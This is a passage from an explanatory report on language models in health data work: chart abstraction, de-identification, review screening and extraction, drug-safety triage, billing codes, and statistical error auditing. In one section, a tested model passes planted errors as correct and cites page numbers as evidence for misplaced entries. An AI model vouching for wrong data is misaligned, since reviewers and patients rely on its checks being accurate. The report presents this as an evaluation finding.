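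| Schwartz | Selected notes on 26 real patients, sorted by visit | 92% of pain scores and 94% of improvement scores | 2–3 minutes per patient instead of about 30 |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Passages found by searching 100 real patients' full charts | At least 90% on 13 variables for the best two models | 1–11 minutes per patient |

Accuracy varied with the type of question. The lung disease questions mostly had yes/no answers in the note. Nearly every model recognised sarcoidosis almost perfectly, probably because a biopsy usually settles the diagnosis. Accuracy was lower on whether symptoms were getting worse, generally between 80% and 90%, partly because clinicians had copied old text into new notes and the notes contained contradictions. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b to choose among seven disease categories, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 91.1%.

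Similarly, in the breast cancer study, the best model agreed with the specialist on 99% of patients about whether the cancer had returned, but models had more trouble reconstructing courses of treatment. Dickerson and colleagues compared two lists of courses by dividing the number on both lists by the number on either list. A second oncologist scored 0.86 against the first, and the best two models scored 0.77 and 0.73.

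**Choice of documents.** Chen and colleagues gave each model one note per patient, so the models never had to resolve conflicts between notes. Schwartz's team had already gathered each patient's notes and labelled them by visit. The reported times don't show how long it would take to do that preparation in a new project or to write a codebook. Schwartz's figure of two to three minutes includes a light check of the output.

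The liver study had the highest accuracy and was the only one to use simulated records. Its summaries were designed to be complex, but a single summary can't reproduce the conflicts among hundreds of notes. Even with these summaries, the model made two errors that could have affected treatment, both about the cause of disease in patients with several possible causes. Simulation can't explain the whole difference in accuracy, however, because Dickerson and colleagues got good results from very long real charts.

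Reported accuracy also depends on the scoring rules. Dickerson and colleagues counted a date as correct if it fell within 90 days of the specialist's date. The best two models met that standard for more than 97% of diagnosis dates, but the registry needs a time of day. Posta and colleagues used a stricter rule, marking "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma" as wrong if the database had only the broader term "adenocarcinoma". Some of the errors behind their 87.5% accuracy for tumour type were therefore answers more precise than the reference.

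Whether a model is "human-level" also depends on which humans the researchers compare it with. All four models in Dickerson and colleagues' study reconstructed treatment better than the research coordinators, who scored 0.53 on courses of treatment, but none matched the second oncologist. Many hospitals would give this work to coordinators, so a model could improve their data even though a specialist would do better. CathPCI abstractors have formal credentials and agree closely, so matching them is a higher standard.

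Models can also find facts that people miss. Copilot found a pain score that Schwartz's reviewers had overlooked. Posta and colleagues' model proposed a tumour stage for 713 of the 1,136 patients whose stage was blank in the database. The database had no answers to check these suggestions against, so a person should compare them with the reports before adding them.

Newer models are not always better at these tasks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.0%, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.5%. A team should repeat its own test whenever a supplier replaces the model.

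### Removing identifying details

Hospitals usually have to remove identifying details before they share notes for research. This too is a labelling task, because software marks each name, date or record number before deleting or replacing it. Missing an identifier is much worse than removing a harmless word, which loses some information from the note, because the hospital can't take back what it has disclosed. *ClinFly* describes a program that found 443 of 449 identifiers in 50 medical reports, or 99%. Three of the six it missed revealed the maiden name of the patient's mother.

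The best recent results still fall short of removing every identifier. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (November 2026) combined fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and the language model Gemma 4, all on one workstation. The combination found 98.9% of identifiers in nursing notes, missing 10 of 889, but nearly half of the passages it marked were not identifiers. In discharge summaries it found 95.3%, and almost all the identifiers it missed were names Burkin had inserted to fill blanks in the originals, so the rate on untouched summaries may differ.

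Even a small miss rate can leave identifiers in many long documents. Burkin's discharge summaries contained about 59 identifiers each. If software found 98.9% of them and missed the rest at random, nearly half of such summaries would still contain at least one identifier.

People miss identifiers too. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, used 3,650 records from an English hospital group. Sensitivity between two clinicians was 98.6%, and every disagreement arose because one of them had overlooked a word. A Microsoft service found 95.0% of identifying words and GPT-4 found 92.4%. Only 31 of the 17,496 identifying words were patients' names, as most names belonged to staff. Software could therefore miss every patient's name in these records and still find 99.8% of identifying words, so a buyer should ask for separate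 figures for patients' names.

A high average can also hide poor results in some categories. In *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026), the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, found 90% of identifiers on average across nine categories, but no language model found more than 66% of locations. Smaller models that the researchers trained on Stanford notes also worked well on other collections for universal, structured identifiers such as dates, but not for hospital names. The better one found 79% of hospital names in Stanford notes and 39% in an older public collection.

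Language models can miss identifying details that are written as local abbreviations. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 notes from children's cancer care in Texas. With a prompt based on the 18 categories of identifier in US privacy rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96% of the 5,322 identifiers in the notes. It missed 211, including 61 local ones such as "TCH", which staff use for Texas Children's Hospital. When the prompt named these kinds of local identifier, the model found 48 of the 61.

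The reference standard was also incomplete. The models marked 414 possible identifiers that the human annotators had not, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them confirmed them all. After the researchers corrected the ten notes with the most discrepancies, the original prompt's sensitivity on those notes fell from 97% to 85%, although the model's output was no worse. A hospital should therefore have someone check apparent false alarms before it trusts a reported miss rate.

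Asking a model to review its own work can be dangerous here. When Burkin let Gemma reject its own findings, sensitivity fell by about 25 percentage points. A second check avoids that risk if it can add removals but not cancel them.

Hospitals can also replace the identifiers they find with realistic false ones, so that a reader can't tell which names are real if some were missed. Posada and colleagues did this and shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, which preserves the time between events. But *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) warns that occupation, place and family relationships can still identify a patient, and that removing identifiers works less well for some demographic groups. Palacios and colleagues cite a case in which a researcher used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to hospital records in Washington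 State that contained no names or addresses.

A person should read every note before a hospital publishes it, because a disclosure can't be undone. That is impossible with millions of notes, so the hospital should instead keep them on its own secure system and let approved researchers work there. If the only aim is to extract registry answers, the hospital can run the model inside that system and release only the coded values, after checking that they don't identify anyone.

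## Processing published studies, safety reports and billing codes

Language models also process health documents outside direct patient care. Researchers use them to combine published trials, drug companies to handle reports of side effects, and hospitals to turn finished charts into billing codes. The people doing this work usually can't check with the patient when in doubt, so errors can go uncorrected for longer than they would on a ward.

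### Screening studies for a review

A systematic review gathers all the research on one question by a method that others can repeat. The team sets eligibility criteria, searches databases and screens the titles and abstracts, often thousands of them. It then reads the remaining papers in full and chooses the final set. A model can screen abstracts if its prompt contains the criteria. As with trial-eligibility labels, the main danger is wrongly excluding a study, because nobody looks at it again.

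*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models on five reviews. When screening abstracts, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies and reduced the screening workload by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 reduced the workload more but found only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies. One review had 20 eligible studies among 3,966 records, so a model that found 90% of them would miss two. If one of those were the largest trial, the review could reach a different conclusion.

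Screening accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* compared 515 prompts on open models and found an average sensitivity of 83.6% and specificity of 36.6%, with wide variation. Researchers often rank prompts by F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of selected papers that are relevant. The prompts with the best F1 scores found only 72.2% of relevant papers. A review team should therefore set a minimum sensitivity before comparing how much work each prompt saves. A high confidence score from the model is also not enough to safely discard an abstract, since *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found that such scores did not reliably match how often the model was right.

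People also miss studies. In a joint position statement on AI in evidence synthesis, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a person who screens alone has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Rapid reviews often have only one screener, and they suggest using AI as a second. If 40 of 4,000 abstracts were relevant, one person would miss about five. If a model with 90% sensitivity also screened all the abstracts, and a person rechecked those it selected, together they would miss about one relevant study in every two such reviews. The real figure would be higher, because an oddly worded abstract can mislead both. With a specificity of 80%, the model would also select about 790 irrelevant abstracts, though the person would already have kept some of these.

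### Extracting trial results

After screening, the team records each trial's design, participants and results. A meta-analysis pools the results into one estimate, which a single wrong entry can distort. For example, papers report either the standard deviation, which describes how much patients differ, or the standard error, which describes how precisely the trial measured the average. In a group of 100 patients, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error. If a model enters the standard error as the standard deviation for both groups in a trial with 100 patients per group, the trial can get 100 times its proper weight in a simple pooled analysis.

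Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) tested how well AI models extract data from published studies in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*. They used 58 randomised trials from six published meta-analyses on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics. In April 2025 they ran GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3, each with several prompting methods. Recall, or sensitivity, was the share of the required values that a model extracted correctly.

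| Type of data | Recall across models and methods | Advice on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic study information, such as title and participants | 52–84% | Automate, with a quick human look at flagged items |
| Study quality, such as how the trial assigned patients to groups | 70–78% | The model drafts an answer and finds supporting text, and a person reviews it |
| Statistical results | 21–76% | A person confirms every value |

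Prompts that named the outcomes of interest raised recall by about 15 percentage points on average. Combining the three models' answers added about six points, and asking a model to review its own answers added about two.

The advice to confirm every statistical value is sensible but incomplete. Missing values made up 88% of all errors, so the reviewer also has to check the paper's tables for results the model left out. The advice on basic information may be too relaxed, because it covers participants' characteristics, which the models extracted much less reliably than titles and dates.

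Newer models leave out far less. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports a recall of 96.6% across 117,889 data points, with 98.2% of the extracted values correct. A more persistent problem is that models match correct numbers to the wrong items. In August 2026, *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* tested leading models on 18 laboratory papers about troponin, a muscle protein. The models extracted two kinds of binding measurement correctly in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but identified which preparation of the protein had been measured in only 80.7%.

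Trial results have the same weakness, because each number belongs to a particular group of patients, outcome and time point. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes an automated review system whose typical errors include reading the wrong table and choosing the wrong main outcome. The system also confused analyses that count everyone in the group to which the trial assigned them with analyses that count only patients who followed the treatment plan. The second kind often makes a drug look better. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, built a system that keeps each number tied to its study, comparison, outcome and time point. Its F1 score for delivering complete results was 86.29%, which leaves a lot for a person to correct.

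The best evidence for using a model with a human check comes from *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), which compared two ways of extracting data from 63 studies in six reviews then under way. In one, a version of Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person verified them. In the other, people did everything. The assisted process was 91.0% accurate, with major errors in 2.5% of values, and the human-only process was 89.0% accurate, with major errors in 2.7%. The assisted process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

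When a model processes published studies, human checking takes up most of the time. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet study, the model took 4.5 minutes per article alone and 64.5 minutes with human verification, while people working without it took about 240 minutes. A team under pressure will be tempted to cut the hour of checking.

### A model that missed planted errors

Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 2 of 39 errors (5%) when it was tested as a way to reduce human checking. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) planted the errors in data that a person had extracted from ten documents, then asked the model to compare the data with the documents. They developed their methods in autumn 2024. The model passed nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct and missed all the text that had been moved to the wrong row or column. For the misplaced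 text, it even gave page numbers as evidence that the entries were right.

The test was small and the model is old. The documents came from a review of health in town planning, not clinical trials. The model checked five at a time, using a prompt that the researchers had deliberately not optimised. Newer models with narrower tasks may do much better. A planned study, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), will test whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 can find its own errors in extracting data from trial reports. Until there are results for the model a review team uses, the team can plant a few dozen errors in its own data and count how many the model finds.

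A model may be more useful if it extracts the data separately, without seeing the human extractor's answers. Software can then compare the two sets, and a person can settle the differences. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested Elicit and ChatGPT as replacements for one of two human extractors on 30 articles. The tools had F1 scores of 92% and 90%. This method will still miss errors that the person and the model both make.

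### What review organisations allow

Flemyng and colleagues' statement sets the policy of four organisations that publish reviews, including Cochrane, which publishes health reviews. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They remain responsible for the review, must keep human oversight, and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. When reporting it, they should name the tool, version and date of use, and explain why it performed well enough.

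*Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, gives more detailed guidance. When a generative model drafts text or translates a search query, a person should verify the output. For screening, data extraction and quality assessment, the team should validate the tool by measuring how well it performs on a sample of studies from their own review, rather than rely only on a developer's accuracy figure from other reviews.

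Researchers have not agreed on how accurate a tool must be. Cochrane is comparing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with the usual methods across about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, and expected results in late 2026. Cochrane's choice of these tools does not mean it endorses them, and review authors must still justify using either one.

### Drug-safety reports

Drug companies must collect reports of suspected side effects for as long as they sell a drug. Suppose a woman emails a company: "Mum started your blood thinner in May. She had black stools and ended up in hospital." (The example is invented.)

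Staff first check that the email describes a valid case, which needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. This email has all four, so the reporting deadline runs from the day it arrived, even if it went to the sales department. Staff also search for duplicates, because the hospital may have reported the same event.

Next, they code the event in MedDRA, a dictionary of medical terms that regulators use internationally. "Black stools" could mean discoloured stools, which iron tablets can cause, or melaena, a sign of internal bleeding. The company may have to ask the daughter or the hospital which it was.

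An assessor then decides whether the case is serious. Under international rules, an event is serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is otherwise medically important. Seriousness differs from severity. A severe headache may not count as serious, but a short seizure usually does, even if the patient never goes to hospital.

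The assessor also considers whether the drug caused the event, looking at the timing, whether the problem stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and any other likely cause. When someone reports a side effect of a marketed drug on their own initiative, regulators generally treat their suspicion as sufficient, so the company can't withhold the case just because its own doctor disagrees. In the EU, companies must submit serious cases within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90. In the US, the 15-day deadline applies to serious cases that the drug's labelling does not already cover.

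A language model is well suited to finding the four required elements, translating a report, suggesting MedDRA terms and drafting the case narrative, because a reviewer can check each of these against the original. Some errors are dangerous enough to need their own safeguard. Hakim, Painter and colleagues used a model to turn Japanese reports into English narratives, and added software that looks for drug names present in only one of the two texts (*Scientific Reports*, 2025).

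Models are less suited to deciding that an email is not a case, or that a case is not serious, because either decision removes a report from the urgent queue. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 reports are serious, and a model has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 90%. It will miss 20 serious reports and wrongly flag 900 others as serious. Reviewing the false alarms at ten minutes each would take 150 hours. The 20 missed cases could reach the regulator weeks late. Some common statistical screens for new side effects flag a combination of drug and event only once it has at least three reports, so one missing or miscoded case can delay the discovery of a rare reaction while more people take the drug.

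A company can let the model move a safety report up the review queue but allow only a person to move it down. A simple program can also stop any case that is labelled non-serious but contains a term from the European Medicines Agency's list of important medical events. This check doesn't help if the model has already coded internal bleeding as discoloured stools.

Regulators hold the company responsible for the models it uses. In a 2024 paper on AI, the EMA allows fairly flexible use of models in drug safety, but expects the company to validate them, monitor them and document their performance. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in drug regulation bases a model's risk on how much its output influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. By that measure, suggesting a translation that someone checks is low-risk, while automatically labelling a report "non-serious"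 is riskier. CIOMS, an international council that develops drug-safety standards, recommends in its 2025 report on AI that human oversight increase with the risk.

### Billing codes

After a patient goes home, a hospital coder reads the chart and assigns codes for the diagnoses and procedures. In the US, software uses these codes to place the stay in a payment group, and the hospital sends the claim to the insurer. The US diagnosis list, ICD-10-CM, has more than 70,000 codes.

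A nearly correct code is still wrong, because computers treat each code as a separate category. For example, I21.02 means a particular kind of heart attack involving the main artery at the front of the heart, and I21.11 means the same kind involving the right coronary artery. A reader might forgive a summary that confused the two, but a database will count the patient in the wrong group. An insurer's software will probably reject an incomplete code such as I21 but accept a complete code for the wrong artery.

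In the US, the rules for coding an uncertain diagnosis depend on whether the patient was admitted to hospital. If an inpatient's final diagnosis is "possible pneumonia", the coder generally records pneumonia as if doctors had confirmed it. After an outpatient visit, the coder records the symptoms instead. A model that has learned only one of these rules can therefore code the same words wrongly in the other setting.

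Published accuracy figures vary widely with the task. In 2024, Soroush and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* that GPT-4 produced the exact ICD-10-CM code for 33.9% of official code descriptions. That test mostly measured the model's memory, and a system that can look up the code list has an easier task. In 2025, Hou and colleagues reported in *npj Health Systems* that further training on codes and their descriptions raised exact matches on descriptions from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, the best result was 69.2% for the exact code and 87.2% for the broader category, so about 18% of the answers had the right category but the wrong code.

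Developers have since released stronger models. A hospital that tests one should measure its accuracy on whole claims as well as on single codes. If a model gets each code right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, about 60% of claims with ten codes will be entirely correct.

**Systematic overcoding.** Random errors partly cancel out across thousands of claims, but a model can make the same profitable error every time. If doctors treating the 68-year-old woman with the heart attack suspected pneumonia on day six and ruled it out on day eight, a model that relies on the earlier note will still code it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, counts pneumonia as a major complication, which can move her stay into a higher-paid group. The hospital is then paid for treating a disease she never had, and the false diagnosis stays in her insurance records.

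Commercial incentives can make billing-code errors worse. A hospital may buy a coding tool to find missed income, so the developer may design it to suggest extra codes but never to question existing ones. A coder who accepts most of the suggestions will raise the hospital's income, even if undercoding and overcoding were equally common before. Overcoding also happens without AI. MedPAC, which advises the US Congress on Medicare, estimated that more intensive coding would add about $40 billion to payments to private Medicare plans in 2025. AI could spread this practice faster, and repeated overbilling can also expose a hospital to fraud claims.

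A hospital can watch for this by comparing the share of stays with a major complication before and after it introduces the tool. A sudden rise might mean the old coding was incomplete, so auditors need to read a random sample of charts to find out. They should look for codes that the chart does not support and for missing codes.

### Who notices an error, and when

| Error | Who might notice | When |
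|---|---|---|
| A relevant trial is missing from a review | A co-author, peer reviewer or researcher who knows the trial | Before publication, or years later |
| A trial result is wrong | Someone who repeats the extraction | Often only when another team updates the review |
| A serious side effect is labelled non-serious | A second assessor, or a regulator's inspector | Within days if someone checks every case, otherwise perhaps never |
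| A billing code is too low | The hospital, which loses money | Often before it sends the claim |
| A billing code is too high | The insurer's auditors, or a patient who reads the bill | Months or years after payment |

Reviews of published studies are the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, because most trial reports are published. The review team can help by publishing its extracted data with the page and table each number came from. But by the time anyone repeats the work, doctors may already be following a treatment guideline based on the review.

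In drug safety, the person who sent a report is usually best placed to spot a mistake in its coding, but rarely sees the coded version. A patient's daughter who had reported a serious reaction, for example, would know at once that "discoloured stools, non-serious" was wrong. Companies often contact reporters for further details, and could use the same message to confirm what happened and whether the patient stayed in hospital.

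Billing errors cost someone money, which gives that party a reason to look for them, but a hospital has more reason to look for codes that are too low than for codes that are too high. Its auditors should therefore not report to the department responsible for increasing income.

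## Measuring the error rate before launch and afterwards

Complaints, appeals and insurers' audits reveal some errors, but not how many went unnoticed. To estimate that, a team has to check a sample of outputs against their sources. Published error rates are a poor substitute for a local test. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of clinical summarisation. Half of them analysed errors, but their definitions and methods varied widely, and only one of the 32 explicitly analysed the risk to patients.

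### Running a local test

Before seeing any results, the team writes down what counts as an error, how to grade its severity and what rate it would accept, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds. The scribe census has a usable severity scale. An error is critical if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting if it makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence.

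Written definitions make grading more consistent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the census, reports that two language models grading the same details without a written scale had a kappa of only 0.18. A different pair using the scale reached 0.66. Because the pairs differed and the second graded more items, the scale may not explain the whole improvement.

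The team should draw a random sample of recent, real records from the wards or clinics that will use the system. It should keep the scanned pages, transfers and very long stays that a supplier's demonstration would leave out. If 1% of patients have a condition, a random sample of 300 charts will include about three of them, far too few to measure sensitivity. The team can add more patients with the condition, but it has to find them without the model, for instance from a clinic's list. If it used the model to find them, the sample would exclude the patients the model misses.

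Adding difficult cases distorts the overall rate, so the team has to weight the results. Suppose one stay in ten is long and complicated, and the team tests 150 summaries of such stays and 150 of ordinary ones. It finds serious errors in nine of the complicated group (6%) and three of the ordinary group (2%). The raw rate is 12 in 300, or 4%, but the expected rate in daily use is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.4%.

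Two qualified people then answer each question without seeing the model's output or each other's answers. For a summary, they list the facts it must contain before checking the draft against the chart. They work in this order because a model's answer can influence the person checking it. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, a study of people who audit mental health records, found that AI support changed how auditors scored, in varying ways.

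One reviewer is not enough, because qualified people disagree about which errors matter. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), pairs from a panel of 12 practising and trainee clinicians judged whether 117 of the errors that researchers had planted were meaningful. They said yes in 80% of reviews, but the two reviewers agreed on only 69% of the errors. If each reviewer had said yes at random 80% of the time, pairs would have agreed on about 68%.

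The two reviewers settle their differences by returning to the chart, and a third person decides if they can't. Before settling any differences, the reviewers should record how often they disagreed. If they differed on 5% of answers, a two-point gap between two models' error rates may depend on how the reviewers resolved those answers.

The team needs a separate error rate for each type of question and each severity, with omissions counted apart from false statements. It should also record the causes of errors. Clinical staff at Guy's and St Thomas' in London rated summaries that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote from patients' entries in a cancer-care app, and some reported dosing errors. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), who work for the app's developer, found in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* that the model had never received the drug information those raters expected,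 a problem that no change to the prompt would have fixed.

Finally, the team scores ordinary human work on the same cases by the same rules, without telling the scorers which texts the AI wrote. An error rate is hard to interpret without this comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's study in which reviewers reported fabrications in 31% of AI notes, but also in 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

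A team can run a quicker test before the full one. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated errors in their own drafts from 0 to 5 for potential harm. Entering the ratings took a median of 38 seconds. The physicians found that 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%) had an error that posed a serious risk if nobody corrected it. But they were volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes the hospital had asked for, so a result like this is only a first indication.

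The team can also test the system on current patients before anyone relies on it, by running it alongside normal work. Digital Health Insights calls this "silent deployment". It can reveal problems that a test on old, complete records would miss, such as laboratory results that arrive after the system has written its draft.

### How many outputs to check

If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 summaries, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, the chance of finding no errors in 300 summaries is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and 20,000 summaries a year would contain about 200 serious errors. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. When reviewers find no errors, the highest plausible rate is about three divided by the number of outputs they checked.

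Duke University uses a tool called Scout to search and summarise patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a manual review of 187 of Scout's statements found no fabrications. By the rule of three, up to 1.6% of statements could still be fabricated. At that rate, more than a quarter of 20-statement answers would contain at least one fabrication, assuming fabrications fell at random.

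When reviewers do find errors, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. For x errors in n outputs, the 95% interval is centred at (x + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84), and the margin on each side is 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96) ÷ (n + 3.84). If reviewers find six errors in 300 outputs, the observed rate is 2%. The centre is 2.6% and the margin is 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 0.9% and 4.3%. At 20,000 summaries a year, that is about 180 to 860 serious errors.

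| Outputs checked | Highest plausible rate if none has a serious error | The same rate at 20,000 outputs a year | Plausible range if 2% have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 errors | 0.6–7.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 200 errors | 0.9–4.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 errors | 1.3–3.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 errors | 1.6–2.6% |

A team that will accept a serious error rate of at most 1% should compare that limit with the top of the range rather than the observed rate. A test of 300 outputs then passes only if reviewers find no serious errors.

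Comparing two systems takes more outputs. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed 115 notes from the census, the plausible range for the share of notes with an error was 20.5% to 36.6%. They warn that a test of this size can't distinguish two products whose error rates are ten percentage points apart. Serious errors are rarer, so small differences in their rate are even harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, a team would need about 1,140 outputs from before the change and as many from after it.

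These formulas assume that errors are independent, but in chart abstraction they often aren't, because one misread document can produce several wrong answers about the same patient. For the same effort, a team usually learns more from 100 patients with three questions each than from three patients with 100 questions each.

### How the counting method changes the result

Fox and colleagues took 1,295 possible errors from those 115 notes and had Claude Opus 5 judge each one under two instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if the note was at all defensible. The lenient one was to uphold anything, however minor, that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record. With the same model, evidence and settings, the share of possible errors upheld rose from 9.3% under the strict instruction to 79.0% under the lenient one, and the share of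 notes with at least one upheld error rose from 28% to 97%.

Text under the wrong heading accounts for some of the difference. The census's strict review upheld 4% of complaints about misplaced text, and the lenient review upheld 89%. A clinic might well want such text moved without thinking the error endangers anyone. The lenient instruction also reversed the ranking of two of the three scribes, so a buyer's conclusion could depend on which instruction was used. Error rates varied with the reviewing model too, and under the strict instruction GPT-5.5 found errors in 55% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5 did.

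Clinicians and software can find different error rates in the same notes. Fox and colleagues cite a preprint by employees of a scribe supplier in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed real errors, or the software may have flagged things that didn't matter. Asking more clinicians might not settle which, because when ten clinicians in a related study judged whether flagged errors were genuine, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa.

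Another supplier's preprint, *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), tested two definitions of fabrication on notes from 100 consultations. When a language model applied a strictly literal definition, the average fabrication rate was 35.2%. When it accepted reasonable clinical inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. The researchers took the match as confirmation that the literal definition had inflated the count. The match is suggestive, but the model and the annotators could have reached similar rates by flagging different statements.

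Sometimes an automated score measures something irrelevant. In the cancer-app study, a Mistral model scored 103 summaries and gave some low marks for completeness. Ahmad and colleagues read those summaries and found that the model had marked them down mainly for not repeating the patient's name after the first sentence.

A team should store its counting rules, reviewers' instructions and any model versions with each result, and compare only rates measured in the same way. A strict count of critical errors is probably the better guide to safety, while a lenient count better indicates how much editing clinicians will have to do.

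Buyers need the same details from suppliers. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises organisations to ask for evidence on errors and omissions, but there is no standard way to count them. Fox and colleagues point to a supplier that advertised a 90.2% success rate at capturing information but had counted omissions as defects only if they were major or critical.

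### When the reference answers are wrong

Teams sometimes save effort by taking reference answers from clinicians' existing notes or a public test set, but both can contain many errors.

For their companion paper, Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' notes with the consultation transcripts in two public collections. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. Other discrepancies included a doctor's tentative remark about "a little contusion" that became a definite diagnosis in the note. A concise note can properly leave things out, and a more lenient audit would have found fewer problems. But a team that scores a scribe against notes like these can mark it down for correctly recording something the clinician left out.

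The researchers therefore built their answers from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each consultation, and three other models checked the list. They tested the method on consultations that people had written for the study, each with a list of its facts. In the 27 consultations that passed the models' checks, the method recovered 646 of the 650 listed facts.

Reference answers that a model helped to write can also be wrong. MedCalc-Bench is a public test in which models calculate medical scores from patient descriptions. To produce the reference answers, its developers used GPT-4 to extract the values and scripts to do the calculations. For *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro audit each of the 1,047 test items five times. In 279 items (26.6%), at least four of the five audits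 found a clinically significant error. In one item, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. The answer to another included a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

Gemini then recalculated the scores without seeing the original answers, and physicians worked out 50 of the most disputed ones themselves. Their answers matched 20% of the original answers and 74% of the new ones. Those percentages apply only to disputed items, but across the whole test, the original answers made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than the corrected ones did.

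A local team can find mistakes in its own reference answers by rechecking those that differ from the model's. If it rechecks only those, its corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it, because mistakes shared by the model and the reference stay hidden. The team should also recheck a random sample of the answers that match. Reviewers shouldn't know which answer came from the model.

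### Monitoring after launch

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a monitoring plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA.

A system can change a good deal after testing. Duke tried Scout in seven specialties in late 2025, and by August 2026 staff had entered 46,485 different prompts. Between May and July 2026, Duke also replaced the option to search a patient's entire record with a two-year window. Shorter windows cost less, but a drug reaction from five years ago may now fall outside the search. Yeh and colleagues did not measure accuracy again in their study of the wider launch.

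**Random audits.** Each month, reviewers can score a random sample of all outputs using the same rules as the original test. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar check, in which radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that software has reported as normal.

Suppose the first test found serious errors in 2% of drafts, and the team now audits 100 drafts a month. It should expect to find about two serious errors each month. If it investigates whenever it finds five or more, it will have a false alarm about once every 20 months. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the team has a 37% chance of finding five or more in a given month and a 94% chance of doing so at least once in six months. If the rate rises to 6%, the chance in the first month is 72%.

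Average accuracy can hide poor results for some patients, such as people with strong accents or speech impairments. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of an alert when accuracy differs by more than 10% between groups. In small samples, a difference this large will sometimes occur by chance. Two groups of 50 patients with the same true accuracy of 90% will differ by more than ten percentage points in about one of every 15 comparisons.

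**Retesting after a change.** The team should keep a fixed set of records with agreed answers, and run every new model, prompt or document filter on it before staff use the new version. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* likens this kind of testing to the control materials that laboratories run. Reviewers should look at each new error as well as the overall rate, because the old and new versions might each make six serious errors in 300 summaries but not the same six. Each test should also include some fresh records, because developers will gradually adjust the prompt to suit the fixed set.

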